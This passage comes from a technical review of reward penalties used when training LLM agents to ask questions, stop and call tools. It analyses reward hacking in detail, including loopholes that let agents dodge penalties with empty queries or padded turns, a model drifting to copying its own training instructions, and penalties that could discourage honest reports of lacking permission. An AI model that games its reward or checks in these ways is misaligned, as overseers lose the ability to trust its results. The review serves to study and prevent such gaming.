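| New examples only | 71.8% | 37.6% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 0.081 | 87.0% |
| Both (BAO) | 69.2% | 21.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% | 0.113 | 29.2% |

The penalties lowered the submission rate in every game, with or without the new examples. In Turtle-Gym, removing the penalties from the full method raised the rate from 29.2% to 87.0%, or from about four submissions to about thirteen in a 15-turn game.

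The 1.7-billion-parameter agents followed the same pattern. Without the penalties, their rates rose from 21% to 43% in Function-Gym, from 16% to 69% in Telepathy-Gym and from 30% to 91% in Turtle-Gym. These large, consistent increases leave little doubt that the penalties reduce this habit.

The new examples alone didn't discourage frequent submission. In Telepathy-Gym and Turtle-Gym, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the examples but without the penalties submitted even more often than the UserRL agent. Showing an agent how to plan evidently doesn't ensure that it will keep planning once training rewards it only for the task.

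In Function-Gym, task success depended more on the examples than on the penalties. The agent solved 37 of 78 tasks with penalties alone, 56 with examples alone and 54 with both. The agent without penalties also solved more tasks on its first submission (26 against 21), but the penalised agent was ahead after the second.

In Telepathy-Gym, by contrast, the penalties seem to have made first answers better. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent identified 23 of the 41 test entities on its first submission with the full method, but only seven without the penalties. At 4 billion parameters, the numbers were 21 and 16. An agent that is penalised for repeated guesses has more reason to ask questions first. Unlike most of the other differences in task success, the smaller agent's 16-entity difference is too large to dismiss as noise from the test set, although another training run might give a different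 figure.

The examples also don't need to come from a strong model. With GPT-4o-mini supplying them for both methods, the 1.7-billion-parameter BAO agent solved 22 of the Telepathy-Gym tasks with a submission rate of 14%, while the UserRL agent solved 19 with a rate of 76%. Yao and colleagues also tested examples of revision and examples of planning separately in Function-Gym. The revision examples helped the agent solve the most tasks by the end of the game, while the planning examples improved its first submission.

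These ablations remove both penalties together, so they don't show how much of the change comes from the penalty for consecutive submissions. They also don't show that the agents demand less of users overall, because the user-involvement rate excludes the yes-or-no questions in Telepathy-Gym, and the agents may have replaced some guesses with those questions.

Yao and colleagues also found that, in Turtle-Gym, the BAO agent kept more of its training score than the UserRL agent did under a different judge. Because the comparison was with the UserRL agent, part of this benefit could come from the examples.

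### Penalties based on the user's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalise an agent's questions according to how hard they are to answer. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model, much larger than those in most of these experiments, to read a bug report and list the functions that need editing, and to search a collection of documents to answer a difficult question. A language model rewrote most of the requests to leave out details, and GPT-5-Nano played a user who knew the full version.

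After each question, the simulated user classified the effort needed to answer:

- **Low effort:** The full version of the request contains the answer.
- **Medium effort:** The user can't or won't answer the question.
- **High effort:** The user has to find information that isn't in the full request, for example by reading the code.

The agent loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. A separate part of the reward covers the user's preferences about how the agent should ask, such as asking one question at a time.

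These results are for requests with missing details. A session counts as low-effort only if every question in it was low-effort or the agent gave a wrong solution without asking anything, so the measure also covers under-asking.

| Reward used in training | Bug reports: F1 | Low-effort sessions | Research: correct | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2% | 37.6% |
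| Task | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5% | 39.6% |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0% | 44.8% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6% | 47.7% |

The effort penalties worked well on the bug reports, where they roughly doubled the share of low-effort sessions. On the research questions, they raised it by three to eight percentage points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the penalties also help with the task, because an agent without them asks many hard questions that don't address what is blocking its progress. The evidence for this is mixed. On the bug reports, adding the penalties raised the F1 score by 2.9 points when the reward included preferences, but lowered it by 1.3 points when it didn't.

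Even with the penalties included in the full reward, the agent went from asking questions on 50% of vague bug reports to 100%, and from 51% of vague research questions to 85%. It asked much less often when the request was complete. On the bug reports, the average number of questions per session rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 during training. Most of the increase was in low-effort questions, while medium-effort questions rose at first and then declined. Without the effort penalties, medium- and high-effort questions both kept increasing.

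One reason may be that the penalty doesn't apply to useful, easily answered questions. A flat penalty of 0.1 per question would discourage those too. Another possible reason is that Sun and colleagues limit each total reward to the range from 0 to 1 when they calculate the advantage. For a task that the agent either solves or fails, and leaving preferences aside, the totals work out as follows:

| Result | Questions | Total | After clipping |
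|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | One low-effort | 1.05 | 1 |
| Solved | One medium-effort | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Solved | Two high-effort | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | One low-effort | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failed | One high-effort | −0.5 | 0 |
| Failed | Four high-effort | −2.0 | 0 |

Once the agent has failed, further bad questions don't lower the clipped reward. Without clipping, if every rollout in a group failed, the ones with the fewest medium- and high-effort questions would get the highest rewards. GRPO would magnify those differences, and the agent might learn to say nothing on the hardest tasks. Clipping prevents this, but it also removes most of the incentive to spare the user effort on tasks the agent is going to fail. The 0.05 bonus remains, and GRPO would magnify it if only some of the failed rollouts earned it.

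The formula that Sun and colleagues print clips the reward of each rollout but subtracts the average of the unclipped rewards. If four failed rollouts had totals of 0.05, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.0, every one of them would get a positive advantage, and training would reinforce even the worst questions. The formula may be a loose description of code that clips the rewards before averaging them. Sun and colleagues didn't train a version without clipping, so the effect of clipping is unknown.

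The agent's gains carried over to other simulated users. When GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o played the user, 75% to 89% of sessions on bug reports were low-effort. This makes it less likely that the agent had only learned what GPT-5-Nano classifies as easy, though none of the users were human.

Sun and colleagues also gave the agent that had trained on bug reports 100 full bug-fixing tasks. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell from 55.8% to about 53% on complete ones. The drop is only about three tasks, and any part of the training could have caused it.

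### A penalty for seeing the same thing again

The most tightly controlled test of a regulariser concerns repeated actions in an environment with no user. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Agents in this game often get stuck in loops, repeating a command that has failed or walking back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

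The penalty applies whenever the environment returns an observation that the agent has already received in the same episode. ALFWorld gives the same reply, "Nothing happens," to every impossible command. The first impossible command in an episode therefore carries no penalty, but each later one does, even if the agent rewords the command or tries a different one.

Dupty and colleagues trained one agent with the penalty and one without it, using the same starting model, settings, random seed and training games for both. After 100 training steps, both agents played the same 128 episodes in familiar scenes and another 128 in new ones.

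| Measure | Familiar scenes: no penalty | With penalty | New scenes: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Returns to a place already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Impossible commands after the first, per episode | 9.9 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Target object found | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |

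The penalty reduced repetition and raised task success, and both effects carried over to new scenes. During training, it reduced repetition before it raised success, which suggests that better exploration led to the higher success. Around step 50, the penalised agent was repeating far fewer observations (51.5% against 66.1%), but the two agents completed about the same share of their training tasks. The penalised agent completed more only after that. Each agent was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

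The size of this penalty mattered much more than in BAO. Dupty and colleagues set it at 1/40 of the reward for success, so an episode with 30 repeated observations loses three-quarters of that reward. A penalty of 1/10 destabilised training, and one of 1/100 gave the same results as no penalty. They used PPO, which estimates the value of each situation with a separate critic instead of comparing rollouts of the same task. PPO doesn't magnify small differences within a group of equally successful rollouts, which may be why a small penalty had no effect. But the games, models and habits also differ between the two experiments.

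The method suits ALFWorld particularly well because the game builds its replies from fixed templates, so a program can detect repetition by exact text matching. Results were weaker in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the fully trained agent still repeated an action or observation in 40.8% of its steps, compared with 43.3% for an agent trained by another method without the penalty.

Conversations with users would need a different test for repetition. A user who is asked the same question twice will probably word the second reply differently, so an exact comparison would count it as new information. A measure of similarity in meaning, such as the one in *IntentRL*, could detect the repetition, but the designer would have to decide how similar two messages must be before the penalty applies.

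## When do regularisers fail or teach a new habit?

A regulariser changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and that behaviour may not be the one the designer intended. The agent can lose useful behaviour along with the bad, or find a version of the bad behaviour that the regulariser doesn't cover.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

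F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount per step. Whatever potential the designer chooses, a policy that was best under the original reward is still best.

The reason is that the extras cancel out. Suppose there is no discount, the potential in the flight-booking task is 0.1 for each detail the agent knows, and it drops to zero when the task ends:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
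|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the date | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Learns the airport | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Books a flight | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The extra rewards add up to zero. An agent that books without asking anything also gets zero extra reward, so these rewards don't favour either agent. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for some common learning methods, they have the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. They can speed up learning, but they don't change what the agent eventually learns to do.

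With GRPO and a single score per trajectory, these terms have no effect. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the terms add the same total to each rollout's score, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless we assume more about the task. A penalty of c per question is one such reward. If we wrote it as a potential of −c for each question asked so far, the potential would have to return to zero at the end of the episode, which would cancel every penalty. Yao and colleagues' penalty for consecutive submissions can't be written as a potential for the same reason.

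Both penalties change the optimal policy on purpose, because the policy that the task reward favours is the problem. If the penalties were cancelled out at the end, the agent would have no reason to ask or submit less. But the theorem doesn't guarantee which policy will become optimal instead, so designers have to find the side effects by experiment.

### Penalties that outweigh the task reward

The simplest failure is a penalty that is too large. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. The reward was higher for posts that resembled ones that had done well with real users, and it was typically between 0.1 and 0.8.

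In the first run, the posts varied for about 80 steps, but after about 100 steps all eight posts in a group were the same bare headline and link. Krishnan and Evans say the model had learned that identical posts were safe. Identical posts get identical rewards and so produce no update. This explains why the model kept writing identical posts, but not why it started.

After a penalty was added for posts that were too similar to one another, the model began repeating phrases within a post. Further penalties covered this repetition, copying the prompt, suspicious patterns and empty posts. The model then began reproducing familiar text, including its own training instructions.

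Penalties can make copying more rewarding than writing an original post. As a made-up example, suppose an original post earns 0.5 but has a 20% chance of triggering penalties that total 2.8. Its expected reward is −0.06, so a copied line that earns 0.1 and triggers no penalties is the better choice. If the penalties total 0.85 instead, the original post's expected reward is 0.33, well above the copied line's 0.1.

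Krishnan and Evans cut their penalties by 60% to 75%, and recommend that the combined maximum penalty should not exceed half of a typical positive reward. Their figures are hard to reconcile with this. They give the maximum as 0.85 both before and after the cut, but elsewhere give it as 2.8 before the cut. They probably cut it from 2.8 to 0.85, a 70% reduction, but 0.85 is still larger than any typical reward. They also rewrote the prompt to stop the echoing, so we can't tell how much the smaller penalties contributed. Their account is useful, but it describes practical experience with one very small model, not a controlled experiment.

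Their size limit also wouldn't guarantee safety with GRPO, which can magnify a tiny penalty when all the attempts in a group otherwise earn the same reward. A large penalty can also have no effect. When all eight posts in a group are identical, the similarity penalty is the same for each and cancels out.

### Penalties that teach an agent to avoid tools

*OTC* (2025) rewards an agent for answering correctly and for using few tool calls. Its abstract reports up to 73.1% fewer calls with comparable accuracy. A later version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, measures "tool productivity", which is correct answers divided by total tool calls.

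Tool productivity can rise while the agent gets worse. An agent that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with 200 calls has a productivity of 0.4, while one that answers 60 correctly with 60 calls has a productivity of 1. (The precision reward that made training collapse in *ASTRA* was a similar ratio.)

Whether OTC preserves accuracy is disputed. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a 14.2% drop in exact-match accuracy under OTC with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But OTC was tested with up to three tool calls per question and the rival method with only one, so the comparison is only a rough one.

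Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that a strong penalty for tool use early in training can discourage exploration, so the agent learns to avoid tools instead of learning when they help. An early penalty for questions can likewise teach the agent to avoid asking them.

The way OTC judges efficiency may add to the problem. According to *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), OTC compares the number of tool calls in each attempt with the lowest number in any correct attempt from the same group. This standard becomes stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. If one attempt guesses the right answer without a tool, the standard becomes zero calls, and a careful search counts as wasteful.

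This kind of collapse can also happen in larger models. Ye and colleagues saw a 27-billion-parameter model drift towards making no tool calls partway through training with a conventional efficiency reward.

### Making the penalty depend on the question

Chen and colleagues try to penalise only the tool calls that the agent could do without. Their method, EAPO, samples 16 attempts at each question and disables the tools in at least two of them. These attempts give evidence of whether the agent can answer without tools. Ordinary training rarely provides this evidence because the agent nearly always calls a tool.

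The penalty then depends on the question's difficulty, d, which is the share of the 16 attempts that failed. A correct attempt at a maths problem with c tool calls earns

d + (1 − d) × e^−(c − m)

where m is the fewest calls in any correct attempt. An attempt without tools is exempt from the penalty. Here are the rewards if one of the tool-free attempts succeeds, so that m is zero:

| Tool calls in a correct attempt | Easy question (2 of 16 fail) | Hard question (14 of 16 fail) |
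|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Because the agent fails most questions at first, the penalty is weak early in training and grows stronger as the agent improves. Consistent with this, changing the strength of the penalty made little difference for about the first 25 steps, while very strong penalties reduced accuracy later.

Like OTC, EAPO still takes its standard from the agent's own attempts, and disabling tools makes a standard of zero more likely. EAPO relies on its weighting by difficulty to protect the hard questions.

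The next table compares EAPO with plain GRPO. Accuracy is the share of maths problems solved, or the F1 score on questions that require searching Wikipedia.

| Model and task | GRPO: accuracy | Calls per question | EAPO: accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, maths | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
| 3 billion, search | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
| 7 billion, maths | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
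| 7 billion, search | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

Averaged over all the tests, the larger model made 18% fewer calls than the GRPO agent. The whole reduction came from search, and in maths it made slightly more calls.

EAPO is meant to teach restraint, but it evidently failed to do so on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that are the easiest maths in the test. The original 7-billion-parameter model solves 90.2% of them without any tools. After EAPO training, the agent solves 92.0% and makes about one tool call per problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems, and call for one that runs from easy to hard.

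In search, the penalty did reduce tool use without making the answers worse. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, removing the penalty raised the number of calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the F1 score from 54.1 to 51.2. Some of EAPO's accuracy comes from another component, which gives extra weight to uncertain words in correct answers. Without that component, F1 fell to 51.4 and the number of calls to 1.48.

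Chen and colleagues show that a gentler penalty can work. They didn't train an agent with OTC for comparison, so they didn't test the claim that OTC's penalty teaches avoidance.

Ye and colleagues fix the standard before training begins. A language model studies a known successful solution to each task, estimates how many calls the task needs, and lists the evidence those calls should uncover. The cost of an attempt is then

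calls / budget + share of the evidence not found

with repeated calls counted twice. Suppose the budget is four calls:

| Correct answer with | Cost |
|---|---|
| 4 calls and all the evidence | 1 |
| 2 calls and all the evidence | 0.5 |
| 2 calls and half the evidence | 1 |
| No calls and no evidence | 1 |

An agent that skips the tools and guesses correctly earns no more reward than one that uses its full budget. Ye and colleagues also add the known solution to each group, so an agent that has nearly stopped calling tools still has something to be compared with.

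Their agents, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, kept making tool calls throughout training. On GAIA, a test of long tasks, they made fewer calls than the original models and solved at least as many tasks. Results on four other sets of questions were less consistent, because the 9-billion-parameter agent made fewer calls but lost accuracy. A fixed budget may keep an agent from avoiding tools entirely, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will drop only useless calls.

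### Escaping through the wording of the rule

Yao and colleagues say their first penalty targets repeated calls on the user that bring no new information, but the formula checks only whether two submissions are consecutive, not whether the agent learned anything between them.

An agent can therefore escape by putting an empty query between its guesses. These are four ways to fail a 15-turn game:

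| What the agent does | Submissions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Submits on every turn | 15 | 0.028 |
| Alternates submissions with empty queries | 8 | 0 |
| Probes 8 times, then alternates | 4 | 0 |
| Probes usefully 14 times, then submits | 1 | 0 |

The rule treats the last three alike. In the hidden-function game, the agent wouldn't even need to invent a query, because it could look up the same test input repeatedly.

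Yao and colleagues didn't test for this directly. Alternating for whole games would give a submission rate of about 50%, and their agents submitted on 16% to 30% of their turns, so they can't have been doing that. But the third agent in the table has a rate of 27%, so the rates don't rule out alternation late in the game.

Yao and colleagues' measurements of query diversity are more reassuring. In Telepathy-Gym, the penalised agent's queries were less alike than the UserRL agent's, whereas repeating one empty query would have made them more alike. But they report this for only one game, and varied questions can still be irrelevant. A better test would count how many queries between two submissions rule out none of the remaining possibilities.

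The second penalty, for failed runs that end early, has a similar loophole. It doesn't apply to failed runs that last all 15 turns, so an agent with no good ideas can avoid it by thinking less and filling the remaining turns with trivial probes.

The agent could also fill the late turns with guesses. Ten more submissions in a row would reduce the reward by at most 0.02 under the first penalty, much less than the 0.10 deducted from a failed run for ending after five turns, and one of the guesses might be right. On a task that the agent is likely to fail, the second penalty therefore works against the first. Yao and colleagues don't report how many late turns were padding.

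In these games the agent cannot return the task to the user, so a short failed run is always a bad one. In other settings, an agent may be right to stop after five turns and report that it lacks permission to continue. The same penalty would then discourage honest reports and encourage the agent to keep trying when it cannot succeed.

EAPO's formula has a different kind of gap, which affects badly formatted output. Such output gets a reward of −1, which the formula then multiplies by a number that shrinks with each tool call. This makes a positive reward smaller, but it also brings a negative one closer to zero. On the easy question in the table above, a badly formatted attempt loses 1 if it used no tools and only 0.24 if it made two calls. An agent that often gets the format wrong would therefore do better to call tools first. Chen and colleagues start from a model that has already learned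 the format by imitation, so this may rarely matter in practice, but they don't report testing it.

Each of these escapes follows from the formulas. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report looking for agents that use them, so we don't know how often agents learn them in training.

### Why a fixed list of penalties goes stale

A penalty written before training can target only a habit that someone expected. Once the penalty cancels out the gain from that habit, training can reinforce any other behaviour that raises the reward, as Krishnan and Evans found with each new fix. The designer could keep watching for new habits and adding rules. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automate this process in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

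Dynalize works alongside a reward model, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people will prefer. In the experiments, a 35-billion-parameter model was trained on two tasks: writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and writing short stories.

A large language model, the proposer, looks for new habits every five training steps. It reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores. It is told to find flaws in the responses that scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those responses. It can write a penalty only if it finds the same flaw in at least two groups. A second check discards any penalty that overlaps with an existing one, and at most one new penalty is added to the list each time.

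A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list. The reward is

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it. All of this happens while training continues.

In counselling, the proposer wrote 20 penalties over 200 steps. Several concern how the agent asks questions. At step 37 the proposer added a penalty for asking two or more questions in one reply, and at step 97 it added one for offering the patient a menu of options. Other penalties cover unrequested lectures on psychology and long restatements of what the patient just said.

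With the reward model alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered the habit. Dynalize can't prevent a habit from starting, because the proposer needs examples of it first.

Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties were removed from the list. The most common habits continued at low rates, so their penalties stayed. A removed penalty sometimes had to be added again. In story writing, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again at step 45, which suggests that a habit can come back once its penalty is removed.

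By the end of training with the reward model alone, more than 90% of counselling replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. These counts come from the same judge that applied the penalties in training, so the benchmarks are better evidence of quality:

| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: step 200 | Stories: best | Stories: step 200 |
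|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, quality peaked and then declined while the reward model's score kept rising. Dynalize ended with a lower reward-model score but better results on both the counselling benchmark, MindEval (scored from 1 to 6), and the story benchmark (scored from 0 to 100).

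The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients in the counselling benchmark and judged the conversations. Two other judges preferred Dynalize by similar or larger margins, so its advantage doesn't depend on that judge. About half of the improvement in counselling came from one criterion, whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic, which is close to what the penalties target. The gain in clinical accuracy was much smaller (3.54 to 3.73).

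Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies to its training data, each favouring a reply without the habits Dynalize had found. Training on the new reward model alone led to the same rise and decline, and the proposer found mostly different habits. This is the strongest evidence that a one-off correction becomes outdated.

It doesn't show that the penalties need to evolve, though, because Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with using no penalties, not with applying all 20 from the first step. A second run on the same task with a fixed list might have done as well. Their model didn't fail the way the social media model did, even though their penalties also add up, perhaps because they introduced them one at a time or because their model was far larger.

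A repeat of the counselling experiment used a simulated patient and allowed up to four replies per conversation. The agent's repetition was now visible to the reward model, but the same decline occurred without Dynalize, and stacked questions and option menus appeared again. With Dynalize, the benchmark score stayed high.

This version of the rule has its own gap, because each penalty applies at most once per conversation, however many replies trigger it. An agent that asks several questions in its first reply can do the same in the other three without further penalty. Penalising each reply separately would close the gap, but the total penalty for one habit could then be up to four times as large.

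## What other training methods change when an agent asks and when it stops?

A penalty can discourage bad questions without helping the agent find good ones. Several other methods try to teach the better behaviour directly. Most of them address the problem that a useful question usually earns no reward when the agent asks it.

### Rewarding a question for what its answer changes

InfoPO rewards a question if the reply changes what the agent does next. This information reward is the increase in the log probability of the agent's next action given the real reply rather than a placeholder. Kong and colleagues calculate it after the conversation ends, then subtract the mean over all turns in the group of rollouts and divide by the standard deviation to get each turn's information advantage.

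The method credits tool calls in the same way, masking the tool's result instead of a reply. It uses actions already recorded, so it needs no extra conversations, but the added computation made training take about 1.63 times as long on average.

The information advantage is then added to the ordinary one:

total advantage = task advantage + β × g × information advantage

β is a fixed weight. The gate, g, is 1/(1 + e^(σ/T)), where σ is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group and T is a constant. If every rollout earns the same task reward, σ is zero and g has its maximum value of 0.5. The more the task rewards differ, the smaller g becomes.

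Suppose every attempt to book a flight fails, and the group contains only the four turns below. The credits are invented, and β is 0.5, as in the UserRL games.

| Turn | Credit | Information advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which airport | 1.2 | +1.27 | +0.32 |
| Asks which date | 0.8 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| Searches for flights | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the traveller to confirm the airport | 0.1 | −1.52 | −0.38 |

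None of the attempts in this group succeeded, so the agent would learn nothing from them under ordinary GRPO. With InfoPO, it still becomes more likely to ask about the airport and less likely to ask for the confirmation.

Early in the training of a model with 7 billion parameters, all five rollouts earned the same reward in 38% of the groups in the UserRL games and 76% of those in the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench.

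The gate works differently in these two settings. In the games, T is 0.5, so for task rewards between 0 and 1 the gate never falls below about 0.27, and the information reward keeps at least half of its maximum weight. In customer service, T is 0.05, and a single success among five attempts reduces the gate to less than 0.001, which effectively switches off the information reward.

### How much information success requires

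Kong and colleagues also derive a minimum amount of information that an agent needs in order to succeed. Suppose the user has one of M equally likely goals, and the agent must identify it with an error rate of at most δ. Then

expected total information ≥ ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) measures the uncertainty about whether the agent is right. For eight goals and 90% success, the minimum is 2.08 − 0.33 − 0.19, or about 1.56 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That equals 2.25 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least three of them. (With two answers it can distinguish only four groups of goals, and it would be right at most half the time.)

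This minimum applies to the information that the replies carry about the goal. Kong and colleagues state it for the total information reward, but that also requires assuming that each reply affects the agent's very next action. For example, an agent that always asks the same three yes-or-no questions and then names the goal will always succeed, but the first two replies don't change its next action, because it asks the next question regardless. Only the third reply adds to the reward, so the total is one bit, below the supposed minimum of 2.25.

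The same gap can affect training. If an agent asks a traveller about seats but uses the stated preference only four turns later, the question earns little or no information reward. The agent would get some credit if it repeated the preference in its next message.

The proof also measures information differently from the program that computes the reward. The proof compares the agent's behaviour after the user's reply with its average behaviour over all the replies the user might have given. The program instead compares it with the agent's behaviour when the reply is replaced by the placeholder "No information found." Suppose the traveller is equally likely to name Heathrow or Gatwick, and the agent then always searches from the right airport. The probability of that search is 0.5 when averaged over the two replies, so the question earns ln 2, or 0.69. With the placeholder, the agent might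 ask again 90% of the time and search from each airport 5% of the time. The question would then earn ln 20, or 3.0.

The difference matters most for needless confirmations. If the traveller always says yes, the reply carries no information, and the theoretical reward is zero. But the agent earns ln 5, or about 1.6, for the confirmation if it would go ahead only 20% of the time after reading "No information found."

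Kong and colleagues compared four placeholders, including random tokens. The average signal stayed between 0.193 and 0.220, so the wording matters little, but none of the four reproduces the average over possible replies. More reassuringly, actions they labelled meaningless, such as repeated clarifications, earned an average of 0.017 in the customer-service tasks, compared with 0.380 for good actions. Their labels can still count a needless confirmation as good if the agent requests it only once. Their separate test for vague, open-ended questions also favoured the full method.

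### What InfoPO achieved

The next table gives the average of 13 scores from the UserRL games, a collaborative programming benchmark and τ²-Bench, and lists the programming score separately. In the programming tasks, the agent has to get missing requirements from a simulated user. RAGEN is another GRPO-based method, designed to keep training stable.

| Training | Average, 7 billion parameters | Average, 4 billion | Program tests passed, 7 billion | Program tests passed, 4 billion |
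|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| UserRL | 0.395 | 0.416 | 43.6% | 46.8% |
| RAGEN | 0.410 | 0.407 | 44.9% | 47.9% |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 | 53.4% | 55.3% |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 | 46.6% | 47.5% |
| InfoPO without dividing credits by their standard deviation | 0.400 | 0.443 | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 | 28.5% | 34.5% |

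The programming results are the strongest. The 7-billion-parameter agent passed about as many tests as GPT-4.1, which passed 52.9%. The average is harder to interpret because it mixes success rates with scores of up to 1.9 from a game.

When trained with the information reward but not the task reward, the smaller agent did no better on average than the untrained model. At 7 billion parameters, removing the gate eliminated nearly all of the advantage over UserRL.

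InfoPO helped least in customer service, where it should have helped most because equal task rewards were most common. With InfoPO, the 7-billion-parameter agent solved 18.1% of the telecom tasks and 18.8% of the retail tasks, compared with 17.5% of each with RAGEN. Perhaps the agent rarely produced the sequence of actions needed to solve a task, which no method of assigning credit can supply.

Results in the hidden-function game suggest the same thing. Kong and colleagues deliberately trained without example conversations, and their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 11.5% of the tasks, compared with 9.5% for an agent trained under the same conditions with UserRL, the method of Qian and colleagues. Yao and colleagues also applied UserRL to a model of the same size, but had it imitate example games first, and their agent solved 52.6%. The two studies' training also differed in other ways, but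 a few dozen good examples may help far more in this game than finer credit for each turn.

Training changed when the agents asked questions. In the games and the programming tasks, the number of turns rose early in training and later fell. In the games, the information reward became concentrated in the first few turns, which suggests that the agents had learned to settle the important questions before acting.

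### Choosing between a drafted question and a drafted answer

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, separates deciding whether to ask from writing the question. It freezes the shopping agent that had learned to imitate an ideal questioner. On each turn, the frozen model drafts one question and one answer. A small trainable module, the chooser, estimates how much reward each draft would lead to, and the agent sends the draft with the higher estimate.

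BACE also keeps a list of the items the customer could still mean, and after each reply a program removes those that don't match. The chooser receives the number of items left, the number of questions already asked, and an estimate of how much the drafted question would narrow the list.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy train the chooser in two stages. First, they play out both asking and answering twice at each decision point in 150 dialogues. They fit the chooser to the returns from each option and to the difference between them, because the decision depends on that difference. They then train it on about 11,000 dialogues with the shopping game's usual rewards.

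| Measure | Imitation | BACE |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| Right number of questions, when two were needed | 89.1% | 85.3% |
| Right number of questions, when three or more were needed | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Right number and right item, when two were needed | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| Right number and right item, when three or more were needed | 47.9% | 56.2% |

All five BACE runs ended at 0.940 or 0.941, while the agents trained with GRPO and ArCHer lost some of the skill they had learned by imitation. Unlike BACE, those agents had to work out for themselves which items the replies had ruled out, so the comparison doesn't show that a separate chooser is better when every method has the same information.

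The improvement over imitation is also tiny. BACE identified the right item in 99.2% of the dialogues and the imitation-trained agent did so in 99.0%, a difference of about five dialogues out of 2,483.

More than 99% of the chooser's decisions follow one rule: ask while more than one item is left. A programmer could write that in a line of code, given the list of remaining items. Learning the rule took 18 to 19 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 3.4 hours for a GRPO run. Reinforcement learning would be more useful where the best rule isn't obvious, for instance if some questions bothered the customer more than others.

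The chooser helped more when the frozen model was weaker. One frozen model had imitated only the real dialogues and earned 0.908 by itself. BACE reached 0.945 with that model after 2,000 training dialogues, averaged over three runs. It more often asked too many questions, but it named the right item 99.5% of the time.

Short training runs were unreliable. In one, the estimated values of asking and answering became almost equal, and the chooser went from asking about nearly every ambiguous request to asking about none, then back to asking about most. Four runs with the same random seed ended with development-set rewards between 0.712 and 0.932. Full-length training brought every run to the same level.

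The quality of BACE's drafts limits its performance. In one dialogue with 39 possible hoodies, it asked whether the item was on the left or right, then whether it was at the top or bottom, and then about left or right again. Ten items still remained when it named the wrong one. The chooser was right to keep asking, but the third question was useless because it repeated the first.

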